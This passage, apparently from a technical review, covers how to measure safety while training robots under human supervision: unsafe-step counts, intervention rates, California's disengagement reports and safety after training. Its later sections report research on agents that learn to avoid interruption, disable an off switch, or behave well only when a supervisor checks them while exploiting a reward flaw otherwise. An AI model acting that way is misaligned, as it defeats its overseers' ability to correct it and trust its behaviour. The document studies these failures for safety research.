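Supervisors' lapses also cluster. Someone who slept badly may be slow all afternoon, so ten episodes from that session provide less information than ten episodes from ten different days. In the extreme case, where each session is either safe throughout or certain to include a crash, 200 episodes in 20 sessions amount to only 20 observations. If none had a crash, the rate of dangerous sessions could still plausibly be as high as about 14%.

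The clean record is still worth reporting, but it should include how many episodes were run with the latest policy and how many separate sessions and supervisors were involved. A better estimate of the finished policy's risk requires freezing the policy and testing it, and that test measures deployment safety.

### How bad, and how close

Counting unsafe steps treats a scratch and a broken finger as equal if they take the same number of steps. Arm A's injury added at most two to its cost. Adding 1,000 for the injury, as in the earlier example of the glass and the hand, would raise arm A's total from 40 to 1,040 and leave arm B's at 40. The choice of 1,000 is debatable, but it is a better choice than adding nothing extra for an injury.

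How long a violation lasts can be a poor guide to how serious it is. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measured both in simulated robots that follow written instructions. Excessive force typically lasted one to four control steps (50 to 200 milliseconds), while objects pushed more than 5 millimetres out of place typically stayed displaced for 42 to 47 steps. If severity were scored by the longest unbroken run of steps in violation, a nudged cup would count as at least ten times worse than a violent blow. Researchers should report the peak force for impacts, and should also report duration for trapped hands or overheated motors.

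Energy is another measure of severity. In their test with the real car, Vignola and colleagues defined the cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and set the limit at 15 to allow light contact. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision that stops the car dead has four times the cost at twice the speed, whereas a count of collisions would treat the two as equal.

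A robot can also harm itself. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) records a violation when a joint comes within 0.1% of its mechanical limit, because operating there can wear out or damage the motors. It also counts unintended contact between the arm and its surroundings. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) measures the peak impact on a falling humanoid's base, its average acceleration and the peak forces inside the joints, since sudden loads cause most of the damage in heavy robots.

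These readings show only that damage is likely. For a real robot, the repair log is a more direct measure of damage. It should list broken parts, the cost of replacing them and the hours the robot was out of use. Wear can build up over thousands of episodes even if no single episode looks unsafe, so inspecting the robot before and after training is useful even when the sensors detect nothing.

Counting near misses helps when crashes are too rare for their rate to be estimated. Suppose an arm never touches anyone in 200 episodes but comes within 2 centimetres of a hand in 30 of them. The near-miss rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 21%. A researcher can soon tell if that rate is rising. Converting it into a crash rate is harder, because a precise arm may be meant to pass close to a hand and never hit it. A careless supervisor may also overlook near misses, so the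 definition of a near miss should rely on a sensor reading, such as distance or time to contact, where one is available.

### Exposure

To compare two safety records, a researcher has to divide the harm in each by a measure of exposure, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking. Suppose a fast robot and a slow one each attempt a task 200 times.

| | Fast robot | Slow robot |
|---|---|---|
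| Length of an episode | 15 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Crashes | 4 | 6 |
| Successes | 160 | 120 |
| Crashes per 100 episodes | 2 | 3 |
| Crashes per hour | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Successes per crash | 40 | 20 |

The fast robot has fewer crashes per episode and per success, but twice as many per hour. The hourly rate matters for someone who has to stand next to a robot for an eight-hour shift, while crashes per success matter for a factory that needs 10,000 finished parts.

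The most useful measure is often the total harm done before the policy reaches a required standard. A method that crashes 10 times per 1,000 episodes and reaches that standard in 500 episodes causes about 5 crashes. One that crashes only 4 times per 1,000 but needs 5,000 episodes causes about 20. The second method would look safer by crash rate, although it causes four times as many crashes in reaching the same standard.

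Rates per episode can also make a robot look safer because it fails early. Eckel and colleagues tested a hopping task in which episodes could end early. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than another method, SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter, so the lower cost didn't show that it was safer.

A robot that does nothing will have the best safety record. *SafeManip* (2026) therefore reports how many of a task's safety requirements each run tested, since a robot that stalls before picking up a glass has had no chance to drop it. *MANIGUARD* (2026) calculates the share of safe runs only among those in which the robot engaged with the task, and sorts every run into one of four classes by safety and task outcome. Such a measure would help distinguish good speed control from standing still in the FOCOPS humanoid.

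### What a training report should contain

No single measure works for both arms, but a short list of figures would show what went wrong with each. A report on training should give at least:

- the definition of a catastrophe and of an unsafe step, fixed before training, with the rule for merging repeated contacts into one incident
- every catastrophe, with the time it happened and what it injured or damaged
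- the exposure in episodes, steps and hours, with the number of successes, and with pretraining and test runs listed separately
- the total cost, the cost rate and the cumulative violation, calculated from individual episodes
- the longest unsafe run, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, and the peak force or energy of any impact
- the 95% upper limit on the catastrophe rate, for the whole of training and for the last policy alone
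- the same figures for each third of training and for each repeated run
- the number of supervisors and sessions, and the intervention rate with its definition
- the result for an unprotected learner on the same task in simulation

Most of these measures can be calculated from one file that records the cost, length, outcome and worst impact of each episode. If researchers publish that file, others can apply a different limit or give more weight to an injured hand.

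## What the number of interventions shows

Researchers often treat a falling intervention rate as a sign that a robot is learning. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag while a person could override it. On the bell task the rate fell steadily, which they took to suggest that control was passing from the person to the policy. They are probably right, since the finished policy pressed the bell in every test. But the rate also depends on how researchers count interventions and on how the supervisor behaves, and a robot that needs less help with its task isn't necessarily less dangerous.

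### One log, several rates

Researchers can count interventions in at least four ways:

- the share of steps in which the person was in control
- the share of episodes in which the person took over at least once
- the number of takeovers
- the time the person spent in control

Suppose a robot arm that chooses ten actions a second practises for ten episodes, with this log:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
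|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Takeovers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Steps under human control | 160 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 10 |

In the first five episodes, the operator finishes the task after each takeover. In the last five, they give the arm a short nudge and hand control straight back.

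| Measure | Episodes 1–5 | Episodes 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps | 45% | 8% |
| Share of episodes | 60% | 80% |
| Number of takeovers | 3 | 8 |
| Time in control | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |

The share of steps in which the robot needed help fell by more than 80%, but the number of takeovers nearly tripled. If each takeover pulled the gripper away from someone's hand, the number of takeovers is the better measure of danger.

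Even the share of steps has more than one version. *UniIntervene* divides all the human steps in three training runs by all the robot's steps. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* calculates a share for each episode and then averages the shares over ten episodes. For episodes 1 to 5 in the log, the first method gives 45% and simple averaging gives 36%, because the operator helped most in the longest episodes. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) pools the steps of the latest five episodes:

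ρₖ = (uₖ₋₄ + … + uₖ) / (Tₖ₋₄ + … + Tₖ)

Here uₖ is the number of steps the operator controlled in episode k, and Tₖ is the episode's length. The same paper compares four policies, two of which ran with the takeover pedal disabled. It rightly leaves those two out of its intervention plot, where they would show zero interventions because the operator could not take over.

The human's share of steps equals the human's share of time only if human and robot steps last equally long, as they did in *Res-HIL* (2026). Neither share includes the time a person spends watching. Jin and colleagues, for example, count only their installer's minutes in control as "cumulative installer supervision".

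Researchers also have to decide whether to count help from software. People controlled 54.03% of training steps under HIL-SERL and only 0.77% under *UniIntervene++*. With software help included, the share under *UniIntervene++* was 56%, so its robot got about as much help as the one under HIL-SERL. On towel folding, the human share was 76.57% under HIL-SERL and zero under *UniIntervene++*, but these shares don't measure how dangerous the task was under either system.

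Rates from different papers are even harder to compare. *UniIntervene* reports that its method cut human interventions by 57% relative to HIL-SERL. When *UniIntervene++* compared the same two methods, the human share fell from 54.03% with HIL-SERL to 18.84% with UniIntervene, a cut of 65%. Both papers used the same model of arm on five tasks, but the tasks and operators may have differed, so rates should not be compared across papers.

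### Attempted and realised harm

*Attempted harm* is the harm a robot would cause if nobody stopped it, and *realised harm* is the harm that happens. Suppose a robot would cause an accident in 2% of episodes if nobody stopped it, and the supervisor misses 5% of those. Accidents then happen in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of episodes, or 0.1%. In 1,000 episodes, the supervisor prevents 19 of the 20 accidents the robot would have caused practising alone.

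An intervention log doesn't separate these quantities. Let a be the share of episodes in which the robot heads for danger, m the share of those dangers that the supervisor misses, and f the share of episodes in which the supervisor takes over although no harm would have followed. If no episode has more than one takeover, then

share of episodes with a takeover = a(1 − m) + f

share of episodes with harm = a × m

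The term f can be large because, as *Q-OIL* found, people tend to step in when progress stalls. With f at 8.1%, the supervisor in the example takes over in 10% of episodes. Now suppose that this rate falls to 5%. At least three different changes could explain it:

| | Heads for danger (a) | Missed (m) | Harmless takeovers (f) | Takeover rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 5% | 8.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
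| Safer robot | 1% | 5% | 4.05% | 5% | 0.05% |
| More tolerant supervisor | 2% | 5% | 3.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Less attentive supervisor | 2% | 52.5% | 4.05% | 5% | 1.05% |

The tolerant supervisor in the table has stopped correcting slow or clumsy movements but still catches the same dangers. A supervisor who also let dangerous movements run longer would miss more of them, and harm would rise. With the inattentive supervisor, harm is 21 times as frequent as with the safer robot, even though the intervention rate is the same. This difference may not show up soon in the crash record, because even the inattentive supervisor has a 12% chance of getting through 200 episodes without an accident.

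A rising success rate makes it less likely that the supervisor is inattentive, because a robot should fail more often when nobody corrects its mistakes. But this check misses dangers that don't interrupt the task, such as an arm brushing past someone's face before successfully closing the bin lid.

The two curves can also move together simply because of how success is counted. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* counts an episode as a success only if the robot finishes it without help. This is a fair test of the policy, and stricter than counting assisted episodes as successes. But suppose the robot could finish 80 of 100 episodes alone and the operator needlessly nudges it in 30 of those 80. The recorded success rate is 50%. If the operator stops nudging, the success rate rises to 80% and the intervention rate falls, although the robot hasn't changed.

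### What three recent papers report

Three papers from December 2025 to October 2026 on training real robot arms under human supervision are directly comparable: *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, *UniIntervene++*, and the study by Mo and colleagues.

| Paper | Success | Intervention rate | Collisions, damage or emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* | Unassisted episodes during training, and separate tests | Human steps divided by all steps in each episode | No count |
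| Mo and colleagues | Recent episodes during training, and tests without help | A smoothed curve, with no definition of the rate | No count |
| *UniIntervene++* | 60 tests per task after training | Share of steps under human control, and share under any assistance | No count |

All three papers report success and an intervention rate, but none gives a number of collisions, damaged parts or emergency stops in its text or tables. Three papers are too few to show how common this omission is. The researchers may have had no accidents to report, but without a line such as "no collisions in 40 minutes of training", a reader can't tell whether no accidents happened or nobody recorded them.

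Some of the data probably exist already. The scheduler in *UniIntervene++* keeps force statistics for each stretch of control. The software also shortens the robot's unassisted stretches after a safety failure, so it must be able to detect such failures. In the study by Mo and colleagues, the robot's observations included force and torque readings.

The instructions to operators also affect the curves. Under the procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, the operator completes the first few episodes and steps in less after that, so the intervention rate would start at 100% and then drop even if the robot learned nothing. Because the published curves average each episode with the nine before it, the drop would look like gradual improvement.

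The researchers used the same operator for every method on a given task, which removes differences between operators as a source of error. When pushing a T-shaped block, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to complete an episode and an unskilled one needed 125. Two people who take over equally often can therefore produce different shares of human-controlled steps.

### California's disengagement reports

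Testing of self-driving cars has had the same problem for longer. California rules dating from 2014 required companies with test permits to report every year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The state calls this a *disengagement*. The reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) released in February 2026 cover more than 9 million test miles.

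California's disengagement reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), so ranking companies by miles per disengagement can mislead. The reports leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and cars operating under a deployment permit, so a company could do its riskiest testing elsewhere and report only the easier miles.

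Ranking companies by disengagement rate would also penalise caution. Suppose two companies run identical cars for 100,000 miles each, and each car heads for danger ten times. Company A's drivers take over all ten times, and another 90 times as a precaution, which makes one disengagement per 1,000 miles. Company B's drivers wait until they are sure, so they take over in time nine times and crash once. Company B has one disengagement per 11,000 miles or so, which looks about 11 times better than Company A's rate.

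Even official descriptions of a disengagement differ. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) limits the term to detected failures of the technology and situations in which someone must take over or switch the system off for safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Companies that read the rule in these two ways would report very different numbers for the same driving.

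The events also vary widely in seriousness. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to a report quoted by the California State Assembly, the software had mistaken a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location and shut itself down, and the crash followed within 2.5 seconds. A simple count would give that shutdown the same weight as a driver taking the wheel early before roadworks.

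The DMV concluded that disengagement reports gave no "meaningful safety insights" and replaced them in rules that it adopted on 28 April 2026. The change also answered complaints that companies had to report routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies that test self-driving cars to report:

- every takeover by a test driver in response to a system failure, with the time, place and cause
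- every case in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
- the miles each car drives in autonomous mode
- hard braking by the software on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph
- collisions, in the format that federal regulators use

Companies must also pass on any notice from a police officer who sees one of their cars break a traffic law. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking as new safety metrics.

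Hard braking is the most useful addition for comparing records, because it doesn't depend on a driver's opinion. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The company also reports what the software classified as the reason for braking, with "no recognized object" as one option. Needless braking is itself a hazard. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

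The new system, which replaced a count that included too many harmless takeovers, may miss some that prevented a death. It counts a braking event only when the software brakes, so an emergency stop by the test driver isn't recorded as one. The stop is recorded as a system failure only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the software from driving reliably. If every component works normally but the car misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver brakes in time, one company might report this as degraded performance, while another might call it a precaution and leave it out.

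### Replaying a takeover in simulation

A developer can try to find out which takeovers prevented harm by replaying them without the supervisor:

1. Rebuild the scene in a simulator as it was just before the takeover, including the speed and position of the robot and everything near it.
2. Load the version of the policy that was in control, and let it continue.
3. Choose how people nearby will move, either by repeating their recorded movements or by using a model that lets them react.
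4. Run the scene many times, varying whatever the log leaves uncertain, such as friction or sensor noise.
5. Calculate p, the share of runs that end in harm.

The sum of p over all takeovers estimates how many accidents the supervisor prevented. Suppose a robot practises for 400 episodes with 40 takeovers. In the replays, p is 0 for 30 takeovers, 0.5 for six and 1 for four, so the supervisor prevented about seven accidents. If one accident also happened, the robot headed for harm about eight times, or in 2% of episodes, and the supervisor missed about one in eight of these cases. Neither rate can be calculated from the intervention count alone.

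Volvo similarly simulated the Tempe crash to estimate what the car's factory automatic braking system would have done if Uber hadn't switched it off.

The estimate depends first on how accurately the developer reconstructs the scene. Suppose the robot was moving toward a hand that its cameras had missed. If the developer rebuilds the scene from the robot's sensors alone, the simulation will not include the hand, so the replay will end harmlessly and the takeover will look unnecessary. This error hides the cases that matter most, so the developer also needs footage from a separate camera or the supervisor's account of what they saw.

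People's recorded movements after the takeover are also unreliable, because they were partly a response to it. Someone who left their hand on the table after seeing the arm stop might have pulled it away if the arm had kept coming, so replaying the recording could exaggerate the danger. A model of human reactions can understate the danger if it gives people faster reflexes than they have.

The simulator also has to model the physics accurately. It can usually predict whether an arm would have reached a certain point, but it can't as easily predict whether a glass would have slipped from the gripper, because simulators simplify contact. If 100 replays end without harm, p could still be as high as 3%, even in a perfect simulator. Running 10,000 replays would lower that limit but wouldn't correct errors in the simulator.

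Finally, the replay assumes that nobody would have stepped in later. A supervisor who took over two seconds before a collision might still have been able to prevent it one second later. So p describes what the robot would have done alone, which is the right measure of attempted harm but overstates how much difference that particular takeover made.

Developers have an interest in finding that most takeovers were unnecessary, and they usually choose the simulator used to judge this. California's new rules address this by requiring companies to report every takeover after a system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations". The same rule is sensible for robot training. Researchers can publish replay results next to the full count, but shouldn't use them to remove events from it.

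### Making the count informative

The easiest improvement is to record why each takeover happened. Right after handing back control, the supervisor could choose a reason from a short list, such as danger to a person, danger to equipment, stalled progress or deliberate teaching. A falling rate of takeovers for danger would then be some evidence of a safer robot, while a falling rate for stalled progress would mainly show that the robot had improved at the task.

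The purpose of a takeover also affects what the robot learns. In Mo and colleagues' main version of training on the sandbag task, the operator moved the robot close to the desired path. In a second version, the operator only steered it away from unsafe regions. With these safety-only takeovers, their method's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, and a competing method's fell from 66% to 30%. Two training runs with the same number of takeovers can therefore produce very different policies.

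Supervisors should also write down their threshold for taking over before a session starts, for instance "I take over if the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of a hand while moving faster than 10 centimetres a second". Software can then count how often the gripper crossed the threshold and how often a takeover followed. If both counts halve, the robot has probably improved, but if only takeovers halve, the supervisor has become more tolerant or less attentive. Some warning signs, such as an insecure grip, are hard to express as a number, so supervisors would have to use a few example recordings as the threshold.

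Neither record shows dangers that the supervisor overlooked and the sensors didn't measure. To find those, a second person has to review recordings of randomly chosen episodes without a takeover. Suppose a supervisor takes over in 100 of 1,000 episodes, and 19 of those takeovers stop a real danger. A reviewer watches 300 of the other 900 episodes and finds three in which the supervisor should have stepped in. That suggests about nine missed dangers across all 900, so the supervisor missed about 9 of 28 dangers, or 32%.

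The estimate is rough because it is based on so few cases. The true number of missed dangers could be from 3 to about 23, which puts the miss rate between 14% and 55%. Even 14% is nearly three times the 5% assumed in the earlier example. Reviewing all 900 episodes would remove the sampling error and would take two and a half hours at 10 seconds per episode, which is typical of the log above.

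## Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

When training ends and the supervisor leaves, nobody stops the robot's dangerous actions. The robot in the earlier example headed for danger in 2% of episodes, but its supervisor kept accidents down to 0.1%. If the policy stays the same, accidents will be 20 times as frequent once the robot works alone. The safety of the finished policy therefore depends on what the robot learned from the supervisor's interventions.

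### Four combinations

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, trained a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, which had to keep one of its links within a certain height range. During training, software intervened when the link was about to leave that range. When the software checked only where the link would be after the proposed action, the link never left the range in training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without the software. When the software instead planned several steps ahead, violations in training were rare and the finished policy was consistently safe by itself.

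Training without such protection can also produce either a safe or an unsafe policy. In the CRAX benchmark, a simulated humanoid trained with PPOLag exceeded its speed limit while learning but was within it by the end of training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that learned to cross a small grid where it could slip into lava. Without protection, the program learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

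| | Safe finished policy | Unsafe finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe training | Half-cheetah, software planning several steps ahead | Half-cheetah, software checking one step ahead |
| Unsafe training | CRAX humanoid trained with PPOLag | Unprotected program in the lava grid |

Neither kind of safety implies the other, so researchers need separate evidence for each.

### What a robot can learn from being stopped

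Suppose a robot arm proposes to swing left, where someone's hand is resting, and the supervisor makes it hold still instead. The arm gets no reward for this step, but the next state is worth 10 because the arm can still finish its task from there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot learns different things from this step depending on how the software records it.

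| What the software records | Training signal | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's action, "hold still" | Reduce (policy's action − supervisor's action)² | To copy the correction |
| The robot's action, "swing left", with a penalty of −1 and the end of the episode | Move the estimate for "swing left" towards −1 | To avoid what led to the stop |
| The robot's action, "swing left", with the reward and next state that followed | Move the estimate for "swing left" towards 9 | Nothing about the danger |

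In the last case, the supervisor has prevented the swing's consequence, and the software records the result of holding still as the result of the swing. Swinging towards a hand therefore looks like a good action. If the software discards that moment instead, its estimate for the swing doesn't change, and it may propose the same swing next time.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains why software often records the action the robot proposed, even when a safety filter replaced it. *On-policy* reinforcement learning methods can learn only from actions their current policy chose. If the filter replaces some of those actions, the method learns as if the world were safer than it is, and the robot may come to depend on the filter and do badly without it. *Off-policy* methods can learn from anyone's actions, so they can also learn from the filter's action as if an expert had chosen it.

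*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) shows how severe this dependence can be. Three simulated robots learned to reach their goals among four obstacles while a filter prevented collisions. When the researchers removed the filter, policies trained with a standard algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes. The paper attributes this to *action aliasing*, in which the filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action, so the learner can't distinguish a dangerous proposal from a harmless one. Policies trained with a second algorithm, which keeps them close to actions in the recorded data, collided in 8.0% of episodes.

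The remedy was to train the policy to imitate a reference controller with the filter switched on. Policies trained this way caused no collisions in the original setting, even without the filter. Imitation alone can't do better than the reference controller, so the method also rewards reaching the goal. Giving that reward more weight raised the share of robots reaching their goals from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%, but also led to more collisions in crowds larger than those in training.

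### When the learning rule decides the outcome

A robot can also learn to avoid the supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot does better by staying indoors to sort boxes. The interruptions were meant only to keep the robot dry, but they also changed the task it learns.

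A learner is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether a learner has this property depends on which next action its update rule uses to estimate future reward:

- Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimate, whether or not the supervisor would allow it.
- Sarsa, another classic method, uses the next action that was really carried out, including the supervisor's.
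- A modified version, Safe-Sarsa, uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. In the warehouse example, a robot using Q-learning would eventually value outdoor work as if people never interrupted it when it rained.

The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state. If the supervisor always stops it at the edge of a cliff, it never learns what lies beyond, so it must ignore some interruptions, though fewer as training goes on. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot obeys the button with probability 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, it would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share, but no supervisor would knowingly let the robot ignore any button press meant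 to prevent a true catastrophe. If the supervisor blocks every catastrophic action, the proof no longer applies, because the robot never learns what those actions do.

Safe interruptibility also solves a different problem from dependence on the supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct. If the arm's reward doesn't count an injured hand as a loss, a safely interruptible arm will learn to swing through the hand, because that earns the most reward when nobody interrupts it.

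*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any process that changes a robot's actions, including a supervisor who first tests the policy in simulation. In the experiment, a program chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploitation earns 1 and 3. If the program chooses reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program receives a penalty of 3. In 10% of episodes, the program gets the opposite of its choice.

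| Learning rule | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit and is stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit and is stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% rule. Virtual Sarsa uses the same update as Safe-Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa uses the same update as ordinary Sarsa. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, found a policy that behaves well when the supervisor checks it and exploits the flaw in the reward otherwise. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because with these algorithms the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

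*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gave an earlier explanation, that off-policy methods ignore interruptions, unlike on-policy methods. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores them, so Langlois and Everitt conclude that whether a method ignores interruptions depends on the quantity it is built to maximise.

Ignoring changed actions also has a drawback. In another test, the program can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the off switch alone but drink the whisky, while the other two methods avoid the whisky but disable the off switch. A real robot faces the same problem if it can damage its own motors. The designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording damage as part of how the world works and the supervisor's override as a change of action.

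A learner that ignores interventions keeps attempting whatever its reward favours, and the supervisor can see those attempts. A learner that takes interventions into account may learn to avoid the danger or to avoid being checked, and the intervention rate could fall in either case.

### Attempts that never stop

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a protected learner eventually stops attempting catastrophes. Their Pong player mastered the game while a classifier blocked every move into the forbidden zone and penalised the attempt, but it still attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of episodes. The player picked each move by a weighted random draw, so it may have chosen forbidden moves by chance. The attempts may also have persisted because learning kept changing its network. The researchers switched off the randomness and the learning separately, then both together.

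| Choice of move | Attempts per episode, learning on (± standard error) | Attempts per episode, learning off (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.012 (± 0.004) | 0.003 (± 0.001) |
| Always the top-rated move | 0.079 (± 0.017) | 0 (± 0) |

Attempts fell only when learning was off. Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the rate to about one attempt every 13 episodes. Saunders and colleagues don't explain this increase. Perhaps a forbidden move occasionally rose to the top of the ranking, and the player, which always took the top-rated move, then chose it every time. With the random draw, the drop from 0.012 to 0.003 is a little over twice its standard error, so that comparison alone would be weak evidence, but the pattern across all four cells is more convincing.

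Even after the ordinary player had mastered the game, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. Stopping training freezes the policy as it is at that moment, so a developer who then ships it could get a very safe player or a dangerous one.

### Why the network forgets

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) attributes the problem to *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update for one state can change its estimates for others. As the policy improves, it stops visiting dangerous states, and the training data no longer includes examples that would keep the network's estimates for those states low. A learner that stored a separate number for every state would keep its low estimate for the forbidden zone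 forever.

The Pong player updated its network every 20 steps. Once it avoided the zone well, it tried to enter only about once every 100,000 steps, or about once every 5,000 updates. Each attempt reminds the player to avoid the zone. An attempt leads only to a penalty while the classifier is running, but it leads to a catastrophe if learning continues after the classifier is removed.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It learns from a permanent store of dangerous states, which supply half of its training examples however rare they have become. The main network then learns from the target

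r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. On the toy problems, where an ordinary learner kept returning to disaster as long as it went on learning, the new one learned to avoid it indefinitely. On the Atari game Asteroids, it earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes, so the improvement there was only partial.

The fear model has to give its warning while the catastrophe can still be avoided. If it covers only the last few steps beforehand, the warning comes too late. The original method also stores catastrophes that actually happened. A supervised robot could instead store the moments just before each intervention, so that the fear model could learn from them without the damage of a real catastrophe.

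Forgetting gets worse when the robot's circumstances change. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) built tests in which a simulated robot loses a leg and later gets it back, or an arm must avoid tipping over a coffee mug as its tasks change. Existing methods generally failed to both stay within the safety limits and retain what the robot had learned under earlier conditions. Penalising changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks partly helped with both.

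*Who Improves the Robot?* likewise warns that a robot can become less safe while keeping its skill at a task. A developer who retrains a deployed robot and checks only that it still does its job could miss the loss of safety.

### A penalty for being stopped

Wagener and colleagues designed a method, SAILR, to make training safe and also teach the policy to be safe alone. It needs a backup policy μ that can keep the robot safe from its usual starting position, even if it is useless at the task. For each proposed action a, the software compares two estimates and intervenes if

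Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

Q̄(s, a) is the estimated probability of failure if the robot takes action a and then follows the backup policy, with later failures counting for less. Q̄(s, μ) is the same estimate if the backup policy takes over immediately. The first estimate minus the second is called the *advantage*, and an advantage above the threshold η triggers an intervention. For example, if swinging the arm carries a 7% risk and handing over to the backup policy carries 2%, the advantage is 5 percentage points, which would trigger an intervention at a threshold of 3 points.

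SAILR intervenes only when doing so makes the robot safer. A simpler rule that intervened whenever the risk was high would hand control to the backup policy even if the arm were already in a state where that policy would fail 90% of the time and could hardly help. A human supervisor could apply SAILR's test by asking whether they would do clearly better than the robot from the current state.

When the software intervenes, the backup policy steers the real robot to safety, but in the learner's data the episode ends at that moment with a reward of −1. The learner gets no reward for the rescue and loses any reward it could have earned later in the episode.

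For this to work, every state must offer at least one action that doesn't trigger an intervention. Otherwise the robot may get more reward by accepting the penalty. Suppose it can collect 1 per step for 50 steps by running into a corner where the software will stop it whatever it does. After the penalty its total is 49, which may be more than any safe route gives. Wagener and colleagues think this is why the half-cheetah's one-step rule produced an unsafe policy. By the time the link is close to its limit, the robot's momentum may leave it no acceptable action, so the learner can't learn a way out.

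They prove separate guarantees for training and deployment. As long as the error terms are small, these are

probability of failure in training ≤ Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ)

probability of failure in deployment ≤ Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

Here σ is how much the risk estimates may understate the risk, and ε is how far the finished policy's total reward in the penalised task falls below the best possible. The training guarantee holds from the first episode, whatever the robot has learned, while the deployment guarantee holds only if learning has succeeded.

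Both limits are useful only when their terms are small. Suppose the backup policy fails 1% of the time, σ is zero and γ is 0.99, so dividing by 1 − γ multiplies by 100. A threshold η of 0.0001 then limits the risk in training to 2%. The threshold of 0.03 from the earlier example would add 3 to the limit, making it useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The deployment guarantee is even harder to use. If the robot can receive a reward of up to 1 per step, its discounted total can reach 100, so a policy that falls 1% short of that has an ε of 1 and no guarantee. The designer can improve this by raising the penalty, since the general version of the theorem divides ε by the penalty's size. With a penalty of 100, the same shortfall adds only one percentage point, for a limit of 3%. But the larger penalty roughly doubles the possible loss of task performance from interventions, and it may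 make the task harder to learn.

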